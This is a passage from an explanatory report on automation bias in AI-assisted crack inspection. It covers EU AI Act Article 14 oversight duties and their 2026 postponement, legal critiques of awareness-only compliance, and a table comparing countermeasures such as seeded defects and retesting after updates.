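The workshop should compare individual cracks as well as totals. Suppose the old version flags 180 of 200 stored cracks and the new version flags 178. The new version may have stopped flagging 12 cracks and started flagging ten others, even though the totals are almost the same. If the 12 are all beside a particular kind of weld, inspectors who have learned to trust the software there need to know.

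Stored images can't reveal a problem with a new lamp or alloy, so those changes require tests on fresh parts. The supplier should not have access to all of the images, because software trained on the test would appear better than it is. After any large change to the set of cracks the software flags, the workshop should restart its count of random checks and repeat the test with seeded parts, because people may still search as they did with the old version.

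### What Article 14 requires and when

The EU's AI Act makes one of these countermeasures, awareness, a legal duty. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers, the companies that supply high-risk AI systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must remain aware of automation bias and be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

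This duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left Article 14's wording unchanged but postponed the rules for high-risk systems. From 2 December 2027, they will apply to uses listed in Annex III, such as certain uses in employment and law enforcement. From 2 August 2028, they will also apply to systems that are high-risk because they fall under the product-safety laws in Annex I.

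Systems already on the market by then need to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Article 14 will directly cover few of the kinds of inspection where researchers have found over-reliance:

| Use | Position after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|
| Breast-screening software | Covered if it is a high-risk medical device, though the Commission may limit duties that medical-device law already meets |
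| Safety components of machinery | Not directly covered; the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028 |
| Civil aviation | Not directly covered; the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account in aviation rules |
| Quality control unrelated to safety | Does not count as a safety component |
| Audits of accounts or code | Not among the uses listed in Annex III |

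A tool that looks for cracks in turbine discs may fall outside Article 14, even though a missed crack could kill people. Quality-control software can count as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. But the definition refers to a component of a product or of an AI system, and an inspection camera in a workshop is not obviously part of the discs it photographs.

Whether Annex III covers an AI system used to inspect infrastructure also has to be decided case by case. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the annex covers only specified uses in critical infrastructure.

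A weaker but broader duty, already in force, requires all providers and professional users of AI systems to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Under the 2026 amendments, they do not have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

### Awareness as a legal remedy

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier warn that providers may treat Article 14 as a duty to issue a notice, and merely add a paragraph on automation bias to the manual. They argue that Article 14 requires more, because it says that oversight must be effective.

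Skitka's experiment gives some support to their concern, because training that went well beyond a notice did not significantly reduce omission errors. If the law requires only awareness of automation bias, a provider could comply and still leave inspectors just as likely as before to miss a crack the system didn't flag.

Article 14 also places the duty on the provider, although many causes of automation bias lie in the workplace. The provider controls the boxes and the instructions, but the employer decides how many parts an inspector must examine in an hour. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that employers should share the duty. Article 26 already requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and support, but it does not mention automation bias.

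Enforcement would be difficult in either case. One bad decision rarely proves that someone relied too much on an aid, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert testimony and suggest that experts could look for signs of inattention in the times recorded for each decision. This method might miss some over-reliance, because some participants in the life-support experiment made every necessary check and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

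Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that proving a decision was biased requires knowing the correct one, which may be impossible in hiring or in court. This is easier in inspection, because the correct answer for a part with a seeded crack is known. They say that testing each human oversight arrangement by experiment might be the "gold standard", but doubt that European lawmakers would demand something so expensive for every high-risk system. For an inspection workshop, testing with 50 seeded parts and comparing the results with unaided work would be a fairly modest requirement.

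*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address human oversight requirements. A regulator can confirm that a manual contains a warning, but this does not show whether people search differently after reading it.

Technical standards could still fill the gap. Laux and Ruschemeier want them to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that providers have to keep up with the evidence. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines. By then they had published one of the planned standards, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The remaining standards could therefore still require a measured result, such as how often people catch planted defects that the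 tool misses. They should also limit false alarms, or providers could meet the target by encouraging people to reject too much.

### The measures compared

The assessments in the table are based on each countermeasure's effect on omission errors. The last three mainly measure a problem rather than prevent it, but an organisation can use the results to decide where more searching is justified.

| Measure | Effect on omission errors | Strength of evidence | Cost |
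|---|---|---|---|
| Training about automation bias | None found, though commission errors fell by a third | Moderate: one experiment with 144 students | Low |
| Second person sharing the same watch | None found | Moderate: the same experiment | High |
| Second person searching separately | Fewer misses of rare targets | Moderate, but not specific to tool misses | High |
| Accountability | Mixed | Weak: students improved, but pilots did not | Low |
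| Practice with a failing aid | Unknown, though people checked diagnoses better | Moderate for commission errors | Low to medium |
| Deciding before seeing the marks | None found where the aid made no mark | Weak: 20 students | Medium |
| Marks only on request | None found, and more misses overall | Weak: 19 students | Low |
| Explanations and scores | No clear benefit | Weak | Low to medium |
| Avoiding an explicit all-clear | Fewer misses | Moderate: four experiments with 152 non-experts | Very low |
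| Seeded defects | Measures them directly; may also reduce them | Strong as a measurement, weak as a remedy | Medium |
| Random checks of unflagged items | Measures the aid's misses, not the inspector's | Strong if the second examination is reliable | High for low defect rates |
| Retesting after updates | Reveals new tool misses before people rely on the update | Strong for defects like those in the test set | Low |
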